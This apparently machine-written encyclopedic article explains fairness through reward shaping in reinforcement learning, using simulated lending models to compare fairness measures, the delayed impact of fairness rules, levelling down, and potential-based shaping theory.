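# Fairness through reward shaping: changing the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce disparities between demographic groups

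## How a system that learns from reward comes to treat groups differently

Fairness through reward shaping makes automated decisions less unequal by changing the reward from which a computer system learns. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have applied the approach to simulated decisions about people, such as which loan applications to approve, which students to admit and whom to vaccinate first. The reward usually measures what the decision-maker wants, such as a bank's profit, and does not measure how the benefits are distributed between men and women or among racial groups. A system can therefore earn a very high reward while serving one group much worse than another.

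### Learning from reward

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes the parts that every reinforcement learning problem shares. The state, s, is the situation at the moment of decision; for a bank deciding whether to lend, it is mainly the applicant's credit score. The action, a, is what the system does, here accept or refuse the applicant. The reward, r, is the number the system receives after acting. Training adjusts the policy, π, which is the rule that links states to actions, usually as probabilities, so that π(a|s) is the chance of taking action a in state s.

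The goal of training is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the system follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose a bank accepts half of all applicants of a certain kind, and each such loan earns 0.4 on average while a refusal earns nothing. Ignoring later rewards, the value of that state is 0.2, the advantage of accepting is +0.2, and the advantage of refusing is −0.2. The system isn't given these values, so many algorithms train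 a critic, a learned estimate of future return, and use it to judge actions.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, changes the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a batch of decisions and uses the rewards and the critic to estimate each action's advantage, through which the rewards affect the policy. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula that keeps each step small. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the advantage, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, making an action with a positive advantage more likely brings no further gain once its probability has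 risen by 20%.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, chooses actions directly from its value estimates and has no separate policy. A neural network estimates the return, Q(s, a), for every action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random choices during training. After a step that leads to a new state s′, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. A very small difference in estimated return can therefore turn a refusal into an acceptance for everyone in the same state.

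### Groups inside the decision process

A sensitive attribute g is a characteristic such as race or sex, and a group is everyone who shares one value of it. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) adds g to the Markov decision process, the standard model in which the current state s and action a alone determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The reward becomes R(s, a, g), the probability of moving to state s′ becomes τ(s′|s, a, g), and the policy and value function also take g as an input. The model assumes that the system can observe g and that nobody changes group during training.

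This notation can represent several sources of inequality. A loan to a member of one group might earn the bank less, or might improve the borrower's later prospects less. Different starting states for the groups are enough to produce inequality, even without these differences.

### A bank with two groups of applicants

The standard example is a lending problem that Lydia Liu and colleagues posed in 2018 and summarised in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019). They asked how fairness rules designed for one-off decisions affect the groups they are meant to protect once those decisions start to change people's circumstances. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) presented free Google software, built by a team that included Alexander D'Amour, that simulates the problem over many steps. Much of the later research uses this simulation or a close copy.

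In the version by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 1,000 people are split equally between two groups, and each person has a credit score from 1 to 7. The second group starts with lower scores. At each step, one randomly chosen person applies for a loan. The bank sees that person's score, group and history of repayments and defaults, then accepts or refuses. If the borrower repays, the bank gains 1 and the score rises by 1. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses 1 and the score falls by 1. If the bank refuses, its profit and the person's score stay the same. An episode lasts 10,000 steps, so each person applies an average of ten times. The original reward is the bank's profit, which doesn't account for fairness.

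Repayment depends only on the score. A loan with repayment probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. The last column below assumes that scores stay between 1 and 7.

| Score | Chance of repayment | Expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
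| 7 | 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

A bank that wants profit lends to applicants with scores of 4 and above, refuses those with 1 or 2, and breaks even on those with 3. This rule doesn't use group membership, but its effects can still differ by group. In an invented population, 80 of 100 applicants in group 1 have a score of 5 and the other 20 have a score of 2, while group 2 has the opposite mix. In group 1, 64 people would repay a loan (56 of the high scorers and 8 of the low scorers), and the bank accepts 56 of them, or 88%. In group 2, 46 would repay (14 and 32), and the bank accepts 14 of them, or 30%, because the other 32 have a score at which loans lose money on average. The share of applicants who would repay and who get a loan is called the recall, and the difference between the groups is the recall gap.

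The gap is also self-reinforcing. After one round of applications, the average score has risen from 4.4 to 4.72 in group 1 but only from 2.6 to 2.68 in group 2, because the bank refuses most members of group 2 and their scores stay the same.

In this simulation, a system trained on long-run return gains little by lending at a small loss now to create good customers later. Each applicant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of applying at each step. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the value Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues used, all of that person's later applications together count about a tenth as much as the present one. A loan at score 2 loses 0.2 on average, and the applicant's possible move up to the break-even score does not make up for that loss.

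The results from trained systems roughly match the arithmetic. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues ran plain PPO on the original reward and measured a recall of 0.95 in group 1 and 0.42 in group 2. Recall was 0.97 and 0.40 for DQN, and 0.92 and 0.32 for a conventional classifier that maximises profit. When they made repayment also depend on a hidden trait, conscientiousness, which had the same distribution in both groups, PPO's recall was 0.94 and 0.35. Group membership was among the inputs in these runs, so the trained networks may have used it, although it doesn't help predict repayment once the score is known.

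Lending more to the disadvantaged group may not reduce the disparity. Srinivasan compared a profit-maximising bank with one that had to accept the same share of deserving applicants from each group at every step. The constrained bank gave group 2 many more loans, but some went to people who then defaulted, and the gap between the groups' credit scores grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues found the reverse in their version, with a final distance between the two score distributions of 2.71 under the constrained rule and 3.08 under the profit-maximising one. The table may explain why the results can differ. Among low scorers, a loan is expected to lower the scores only of those with a score of 2, so the effect depends heavily on which applicants get the extra loans.

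It is unclear how far these results carry over to real banks, because the equal stakes of plus and minus 1 were chosen for convenience. In its analysis of fairness goals in lending, the Philadelphia Fed assumes that a lender needs the revenue from four repaid loans to cover one default. On the seven-point scale, that would raise the break-even score from 3 to 6 and exclude far more people in both groups. The simple model also assumes that a score means the same thing in every group. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) keeps that assumption, whereas *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses FICO credit data to set a separate repayment rate for each group at each score. With separate rates, a profit-maximising bank would have a reason to treat applicants from different groups differently even if their scores were identical. *Long-term Fairness with Selective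 Labels* (2026) still uses the simple version, with ten scores instead of seven and the same one-point moves.

### Disparities that grow through optimisation alone

In the lending simulation, the groups are unequal before the bank makes its first decision. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the groups start out nearly equal. A contextual bandit is a simplified reinforcement learning problem in which the system sees a case, picks one action and receives a reward. The choice has no effect on the next case, so a disparity cannot grow through a feedback loop. "Offline" means the system learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot experiment.

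Guo and colleagues built several of their tests from ordinary classification data. The system's actions were the possible labels for each person, and the reward was 1 if it chose the true label and 0 otherwise. They generated a log by choosing labels at random, then trained a policy on 70% of the data to maximise average reward and tested it on the rest. On the Adult Income data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, random choice gave the two sexes average rewards of 0.498 and 0.501. The optimised policy gave them 0.902 and 0.737. Both groups gained, but the disparity rose from 0.003 to 0.165. (One table in the paper labels this row "race", but two others label it as gender.) For exam grades, with students grouped by their parents' education, the disparity rose from 0.021 to 0.138.

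The disparities started near zero partly because of the experimental design. A random choice between two labels is right half the time for any person, so almost any learning will open some gap. The tests in which one action made up 90% of the logged choices are a fairer trial, and their results are less uniform. The gender disparity on the income data grew from 0.114 to 0.172, a much smaller rise than in the tests that started near zero, and the disparity by education in data on drug use shrank from 0.131 to 0.072. Optimisation for average reward does not account for the gap, which can widen or shrink, though in these experiments it mostly widened. In these converted data sets, a high reward for a group means that the policy guesses correctly about its members, which may or may not benefit them.

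The same objection does not apply to the paper's one real decision problem, which is when to remind patients to collect a prescription. The log holds about 320,000 records, the policy chooses among 12 sending times, and the reward is whether the patient picks up the medicine. In the log, women picked it up at a rate of 0.73 and men at 0.69. Guo and colleagues report rates of 0.80 and 0.73 for the optimised policy, so both groups did better but the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 7. These figures come from historical records, not a trial on new patients. The mechanism differs from the bank's because no one loses a reminder so that someone else can have one. The policy finds sending times that work better for women than for men.

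### Where one can intervene

Researchers commonly sort fairness remedies in machine learning by whether they act before, during or after training, as Reuel and Ma do. In reinforcement learning, it helps to divide the remedies used during training into those that change the reward and those that change the algorithm that learns from it.

The first option is to change the data. Deleting the sensitive attribute would change nothing in the lending example because the profitable rule doesn't use it, and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues cite earlier work that found this approach largely ineffective in general. Better information can help more. Some people have low scores because their credit history is short, and a bank that could tell them apart from likely defaulters would lend to them to make a profit.

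One can also leave training unchanged and edit the finished policy, for instance by lowering the cut-off for group 2. This takes little work and is easy to inspect. But the new cut-off changes who borrows, who defaults and what the scores are a year later, and the policy was trained without accounting for these changes.

A third option is to alter the learning algorithm. It can maximise profit subject to a limit on the disparity or, as Yu and colleagues propose, subtract a penalty from the advantage when a decision leaves too large a disparity between the groups. The engineer then has to modify PPO, or whichever algorithm is in use.

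The remaining place to intervene is the reward. This approach adds a reward correction, a term that depends on group membership, to the original reward and trains an unmodified PPO or DQN on the sum. The correction may be a fixed penalty or bonus, or a learned function, as in the Bisimulator, the method of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues. Either way, someone must first decide which difference between the groups the correction should reduce, because reducing the gap in loans granted does not always reduce the gap in recall or credit scores.

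## What equal outcomes over time can mean

A policy that makes thousands of decisions can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. The measures in use differ mainly in whose benefit they count and how they combine decisions made at different times.

### Equal returns, and whose they are

One approach is to compare the groups' returns. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy fair if

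|J₁ − J₂| ≤ d

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns of a member of group 1 and of group 2, and d is the largest difference the designer will accept. With more than two groups, the condition applies to every pair.

The reward inside J can differ from the one the decision-maker maximises. In their lending example, Satija and colleagues give the bank a reward for profit and the applicants a separate reward of 1 for each loan granted. The bank then maximises profit while keeping the number of loans per person nearly equal between the groups. Their tests with simulated robots use a single reward for both purposes, which makes sense when everyone wants to reach the same goal quickly. In lending, a single reward would require the bank to earn the same amount from the average member of each group, which is a poor measure of how the borrowers fare.

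A bank can earn the same profit from two groups while accepting far more people from one than from the other. In a small example, each group has 200 people who apply once, with the repayment chances from the seven-score lending simulation. Everyone in group 1 has a score of 4. In group 2, 50 people have a score of 7 and 150 have a score of 1. The bank follows its most profitable rule, so it accepts all of group 1, where 120 people repay and 80 default, for a profit of 40. In group 2 it accepts only the 50 people with a score of 7, of whom 45 repay and 5 default, again for a profit of 40.

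| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per person (original reward) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Loans per person | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The return gap in the original reward is zero, yet the bank turns away half of the people in group 2 who would have repaid. It rejects 45 of them, who are among the 150 low scorers, and accepts the other 45, who are high scorers. A reward correction that penalised differences in profit would not change this. Counting loans exposes the disparity, but a loan that ends in default then counts as much as one that the borrower repays.

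Satija and colleagues also wanted the policy to stay fair during learning, before its effects on each group are known. Their algorithm estimates each group's return with a margin of error. It runs a new policy only if, for every pair of groups, the highest plausible return for one is at most d above the lowest plausible return for the other. Until the estimates are precise enough to identify such a policy, it runs one already known to be fair. They prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, no training episode breaks the limit, and that the average shortfall in the decision-maker's reward shrinks towards zero.

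The guarantee holds only if the starting policy's gap is known to be strictly smaller than d. For lending, Satija and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that grants every application, which treats the groups equally but may ruin the bank and many borrowers. The proof also covers only problems with a limited number of states and actions. For neural networks, they offer approximate versions of the method. In a maze task where the untrained policy was already unfair, these versions started with a large gap and reduced it during training.

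### Equality at each step or over a whole episode

A return adds up many decisions, so an early advantage for one group can cancel a later advantage for the other. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, rule this out by requiring equality at every step t. In their version of demographic parity, both groups have the same chance of acceptance:

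P(aₜ = 1 | group 1) = P(aₜ = 1 | group 2)

Equal opportunity makes the same demand only for deserving applicants, those who would repay (yₜ = 1):

P(aₜ = 1 | yₜ = 1, group 1) = P(aₜ = 1 | yₜ = 1, group 2)

Deng and colleagues' algorithm learns how each group responds to decisions and tightens the constraints as its estimates improve. It violates the constraints during training, but the researchers prove an upper bound on the average violation after k episodes that shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes about eight times as many episodes.

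Two groups can have equal outcomes at every step and still have unequal outcomes overall. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* illustrates this with two rounds of loan applications. In the first round, one blue applicant and 100 red applicants request loans, and the bank refuses them all. In the second, 100 blue applicants and one red applicant request loans, and the bank accepts them all. The two groups' acceptance rates match in each round, at 0% and then 100%. But over both rounds, the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

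Adding up rates step by step also gives individuals different weights depending on when they apply. If the bank had made its one loan to a red applicant in the first round instead, the total number of loans would have been the same, but the step-by-step measure would have changed from no disparity to a large one. A system trained on that measure would be rewarded for favouring the red applicant who applied in the quieter round.

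The remedy is to add up people before dividing. The recall of group g over an episode is

recall = Σₜ P(aₜ = 1 and yₜ = 1 | g) / Σₜ P(yₜ = 1 | g)

which is the expected number of deserving applicants accepted, divided by the expected number who applied. Deng and colleagues mention this quantity as a possible extension of their method, in the equivalent form of an average of each step's recall, weighted by how many deserving applicants that step had.

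*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* generalises the idea to the long-term benefit rate. At each step, group g has a demand, such as the number of deserving applicants, and a supply, such as the number of them accepted. The rate for the group is

E[Σₜ γᵗ supplyₜ] / E[Σₜ γᵗ demandₜ]

and the disparity is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. If supply and demand count deserving applicants and γ is 1, this is the recall gap over an episode. If they count all applicants, it is the gap in overall acceptance rates. A discount below 1 brings back some of the unequal weighting that the measure was meant to remove, since people who apply later in the episode count for less. The rate is also a ratio of two returns, and in general no fixed reward per step adds up to such a ratio, which makes it awkward to use as a reward correction.

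Recall has another weakness, however it is added up over time. Among refused people, it counts only those who would have repaid, so a policy can improve recall by making refused people less able to repay. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* proves that this can happen when a refusal damages people's prospects more than a failed acceptance does. In its medical example, patients who don't get treatment deteriorate, while an ineffective treatment does no harm.

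### The distance between score distributions

The credit gap ignores the decisions and compares where people end up. It is a Kantorovich distance, also known as the earth mover's distance: the least average number of points by which one would have to move people's scores to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For scores from 1 to 7 it has a simple formula:

credit gap = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + … + |F₁(6) − F₂(6)|

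where F₁(k) and F₂(k) are the shares of each group with a score of k or lower. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 6, when everyone in one group has the lowest score and everyone in the other has the highest. The distances of 2.71 and 3.08 that Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues measured at the end of their simulations are therefore large.

A simpler measure is the difference between the groups' average scores. The credit gap is never smaller than this difference, and the two are equal when one group is behind at every level. Otherwise, one can grow while the other shrinks. In the example with equal profits, the averages start at 4 and 2.5, a difference of 1.5, and the credit gap is 3. After the loans, the averages are 4.2 and about 2.48, so the difference has grown to about 1.73, but the credit gap has fallen to about 2.68. Group 2 has gained nothing, and the distributions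 are closer because 80 people in group 1 defaulted and dropped to a score of 3.

### How a fair rule can lower scores

The case for looking at people's later condition rests largely on *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which showed that a rule can be fair when the bank decides and still harm the group it was meant to help. The argument has five main premises:

- A person's score contains everything relevant to whether they will repay, so two people with the same score have the same chance whatever their group.
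- A loan raises the borrower's score after repayment and lowers it after default. A refusal leaves the score unchanged on average.
- The bank maximises profit within whatever fairness rule applies, and may use different cut-offs for different groups.
- The bank is more cautious than the borrower needs to be. Any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average.
- The analysis covers one round of decisions.

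Suppose the bank lends to a group's members in order of score, from highest to lowest. The first loans raise the group's average score. Later loans go to riskier borrowers, so they raise the average less and eventually lower it. By the fourth premise, a profit-maximising bank stops before its loans start to do harm, so it can't lower a group's average score. A fairness rule can make the bank keep lending after further loans have started to lower the average.

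In the previous section's invented population, 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 2 have a score of 5, and everyone else has a score of 2. Profit-maximising lending raised group 2's average score slightly, from 2.6 to 2.68. Suppose the bank must instead accept both groups at the same rate. Raising that rate adds borrowers from group 1 who earn the bank 0.4 each and borrowers from group 2 who lose it 0.2 each, so the bank continues until it has accepted 80% of both groups. In group 2 it has then lent to 60 people with a score of 2, of whom 24 repay and 36 default, and the group's average falls to 2.56. The recall gap shrinks from 57 points to 5, so the rule looks like a success by that measure.

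Group size also matters. The bank lends more to group 2 only because the extra profit from group 1 outweighs the loss, which in this example is true as long as group 2 makes up less than two-thirds of the population. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proves more generally that when the disadvantaged group is small enough, equal acceptance rates can push lending to its members into the harmful range. Equal recall can do the same. In the example, it would lead the bank to lend slightly more, with about 66 loans at a score of 2 and an average of 2.55.

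The paper finds that under other conditions both rules raise the disadvantaged group's scores above what profit maximisation would achieve, so it does not conclude that fairness rules generally do harm. Neither rule is always better than the other. If the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only in their average, equal recall is the safer rule in most realistic cases. But if the disadvantaged group starts with the higher recall, equal recall can make the bank lend less to that group than it would with no rule.

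The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it lends them too little, and a rule that forces more lending is more likely to help. The case for lending is also stronger if refusals themselves do harm, as in the lending simulation by Satija and colleagues, where some refusals lower the disadvantaged group's scores.

The room to help borrowers depends on the gap between the point where a loan stops being profitable and the point where it starts to hurt the borrower. In the seven-score simulation, a loan at a score of 3 breaks even for both sides, so there is almost no room. The gap is wider in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, where a default costs the lender five times what a repayment earns, and a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. The lender therefore needs a repayment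 chance of at least 83% to break even, but a borrower's expected score rises as long as the chance is above 67%. Loans to people whose chances fall between 67% and 83% lose the lender money on average but benefit the borrowers.

There is some evidence that fairness at the moment of decision does not last. In the experiments in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022), long-term fairness deteriorated under fairness rules designed for single decisions, as it did with no fairness rule. Deng and colleagues accept that constraints at every step do not solve the problem of delayed impact, which they attribute to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the groups' well-being.

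### Levelling down

Each of these measures is a difference between groups, and making the better-off group worse off can reduce it. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A bank that refuses everybody has a gap of zero in profit, loans and recall, at every step and over the whole episode. But the credit gap does not change, because refusals don't affect credit scores.

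The original reward discourages anything so extreme, but milder forms occur. Satija and colleagues tested their method in a maze where small agents could use a shortcut too narrow for large ones. The fair algorithms held back the small agents' learning until the large ones could reach the goal reliably. The researchers call this a limitation and warn against using the algorithms where this notion of fairness is unsuitable.

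*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* shows the effect in lending, using credit scores from 300 to 850 and repayment records for white and Black Americans. It compares two objectives that each combine the lender's loss with a measure of unfairness. The egalitarian objective penalises the difference between the groups' refusal rates, while the Rawlsian objective penalises only the refusal rate of the group that fares worse. Both lower the credit-score cut-off for Black applicants as the weight on fairness rises. For white applicants, the Rawlsian objective leaves the cut-off at about 600. The egalitarian objective raises it to 700 when fairness has about 40% of the total weight, which narrows the gap in refusal rates further without giving anyone a loan.

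Levelling down was also bad for the lender. Under the Rawlsian objective, the lender was better off once scores had changed with a moderate weight on fairness than with none, because some of the newly accepted borrowers repaid and became safer customers. In the simulation where repayment adds 75 points, for any fairness weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. Under the egalitarian objective, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because white applicants made up 88% of the population and refusing them cost more than the new Black borrowers brought in.

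These figures come from a single round of lending in which a refusal lowers a person's score by 50 points, an assumption that favours generous lending. With that penalty, a person's expected score is higher after a loan than after a refusal whenever their chance of repaying is above about 44%.

Designers can avoid levelling down by focusing on the worse-off group or by combining several goals in the reward, but neither approach ensures that a learning system will find a balanced policy.

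### Targeting wealth or opportunity

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested which measure works best as a training target when decisions also affect who applies. Its simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on census income data. People become wealthier when they repay a loan, and their wealth stays the same if they default or are refused. Wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group. A group that the lender keeps refusing therefore gradually stops applying.

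Palit and colleagues added a fairness term to the lender's profit. They calculated the term from either average wealth or recall, which they call the outcome and opportunity perspectives, respectively. For each, they tried three versions: a penalty on the gap between men and women, a bonus for the level of the worse-off group, and a bonus for the sum of both groups' levels. A multiplier set the term's strength. It rose while the lender fell short of the fairness goal and fell once the lender met it.

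The study compared three learning algorithms. In most runs, policy gradient, a simple relative of PPO, learned to approve nearly everybody. Soft actor-critic, which also trains a critic, settled on a fixed cut-off regardless of the fairness term. Performative policy gradient, which accounts for how the population will respond to a policy change, earned more than ordinary policy gradient under every objective. The table gives its results, averaged over ten runs of 3,000 episodes each after training.

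| Fairness term | Calculated from | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Gap penalty | Wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Worse-off group | Wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Sum of both groups | Wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
| Gap penalty | Recall | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Worse-off group | Recall | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
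| Sum of both groups | Recall | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |

Penalising the wealth gap almost closed it but reduced profit by about a third. Penalising the recall gap had very little effect. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier fell to its minimum and the system in effect maximised profit from then on. Men, who started out wealthier, filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The recall-based objectives also left between 15% and 26% of each group without any loan, whereas almost everyone received at least one under the wealth-gap penalty.

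Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equality requires a target based on outcomes, but their results support this only for the gap penalty. The other two wealth-based terms overshot, making women's wealth grow seven to ten times as fast as men's and leaving a larger final gap than with no fairness term. The recall-based versions of these two terms left smaller final wealth gaps than the wealth-based versions.

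Those recall-based averages probably hide larger gaps in individual runs. The gap of 208 has a reported standard deviation of 1,329, but ten absolute gaps with an average of 208 can't have a standard deviation above about 660. Most likely, men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and the differences cancelled in the average. The wealth-based gap penalty, with a standard deviation of 82, does not have this problem.

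The paper describes equal recall's failure to close the wealth gap as the delayed impact of fairness, but the mechanism is different. Extra loans harm borrowers in the original delayed-impact argument, but they can't in Eutopia, where borrowers lose nothing by defaulting. The wealth gap persists there because equal recall doesn't change how many people apply.

### What equality costs in the short and the long term

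Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study a related model of lending and call a policy fair if the groups' average scores end up within a chosen tolerance of each other. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that this requirement can cost in any possible case:

price = max over cases of (1 − profit of the best fair policy / profit of the best policy)

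Over a single round, the price, meaning the share of profit lost, approaches 1 as the tolerance approaches zero, even for groups that are almost identical. Suppose a loan would harm 99% of the people in each group, and the remaining 1% are profitable borrowers in group 1 but not in group 2. Every profitable loan then raises the average of group 1, which is already ahead. If the tolerance equals the existing gap, a bank that refuses to make harmful loans can't lend to anyone.

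Jabbari and Wang find that the conflict can largely disappear over many rounds. They consider a bank that lends to everyone whose score is likely to rise, including people it expects to lose money on at first. These borrowers' scores tend to climb towards the top of the scale, where lending to them is profitable, and the early losses become small compared with the later gains. Under certain assumptions, the gap between the groups shrinks and the price of fairness falls close to zero. The tolerance must still be wide enough to allow for people the bank never lends to.

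The proof depends on demanding assumptions. When scores change after every loan, every borrower must have only a tiny chance of default. But if borrowers default 1% of the time, lending to them loses money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repayment earns, so few borrowers could be both that reliable and unprofitable at first. A second version of the proof drops this condition but assumes the bank can observe many loans to the same person before it updates their score. The results were more encouraging in a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, which broke one of the assumptions. The investing bank reduced the gap and also earned more than banks that maximised immediate profit or enforced equality in each round.

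The result also depends on Jabbari and Wang giving later profits the same weight as immediate ones. In the seven-score simulation, later profits count for too little to justify such investments. Only people with a score of 1 lose the bank money there but gain from a loan on average, and they gain only because their scores can't fall any lower.

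## Which changes to a reward change decisions

After choosing a measure of fairness, a designer needs to add a term to the reward that moves the policy towards it. Some terms that look suitable have no effect on decisions. The name "reward shaping" adds to the confusion, because in most of the reinforcement learning literature it means adding a term designed to speed up learning without changing the best policy. A fairness correction is meant to change the best policy, because the best policy under the original reward produces the disparity.

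### Shaping that only speeds up learning

Careless additions to a reward can change behaviour in unintended ways. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a system in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so going back and forth forever earns more reward than reaching the goal.

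Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the system leaves and s′ is the state it enters. If the potential rises by 3 with each place nearer the goal and γ is 1, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move earns −4. The round trip now costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

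The proof is short. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over T steps, this telescoping sum equals γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the system does afterwards.

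Every policy's expected return from state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The value Q(s, a) of every action in that state also falls by Φ(s), so the advantages do not change. If a system accepted an applicant because accepting was worth 0.2 more than refusing, the difference is still 0.2 after shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless one assumes more about the process, any other kind of added term may change the best policy. Some such terms still leave it unchanged, because a bonus can be too small to alter any decision.

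### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation requires that the shaping term use the same γ as the learning algorithm, that the potential depend only on the state, and that the system choose actions by comparing their values, as DQN does. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if the potential also depends on the action, the value of each action shifts by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The system then has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses, or the shaping term can change its decisions.

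When episodes end, shaping can change which decisions are best, because the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the system finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward for entering the first is 1,000γ and the reward for entering the second is 100 + 10γ, so the system prefers the state with no original reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a fixed time limit, prevents this.

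A natural fairness correction is to reward the bank when the credit gap narrows and penalize it when the gap widens, using minus the gap as the potential. Under this rule, the correction has practically no effect on the best policy in the lending simulation, because the weight on the final gap after 10,000 steps with γ at 0.99 is about 10⁻⁴⁴. This holds even though the bank sees only one applicant at a time, because the discounted sum of these rewards telescopes along every sequence of states, whatever the policy can observe, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*.

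Small changes to the formula restore the incentive to reduce the gap. If γ is 1 and the designer ignores Grześ's rule, the payments add up to the initial gap minus the final gap, so the bank gains by finishing with a small gap. If γ stays at 0.99 but the designer leaves it out of the shaping term and pays for the reduction in the gap, the bank decides as if it were charged 1% of the remaining gap at every step.

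Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change decisions made during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience then corrects. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO to cross a small grid with a line of lava that had a single opening. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. Because the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, stepping into lava halfway along the route earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the system ends in lava or at the goal, but an untrained system has not yet learned this. If a lender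 trained its system on real applicants, shaping could change who received loans during training even if it left the final policy unchanged.

### Potentials that change during training

The proof above assumes that the potential of each state is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change with time t:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

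Here t is the time the system arrived in state s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The terms still cancel because the potential added when the system enters a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves, even if the state's potential has changed in between.

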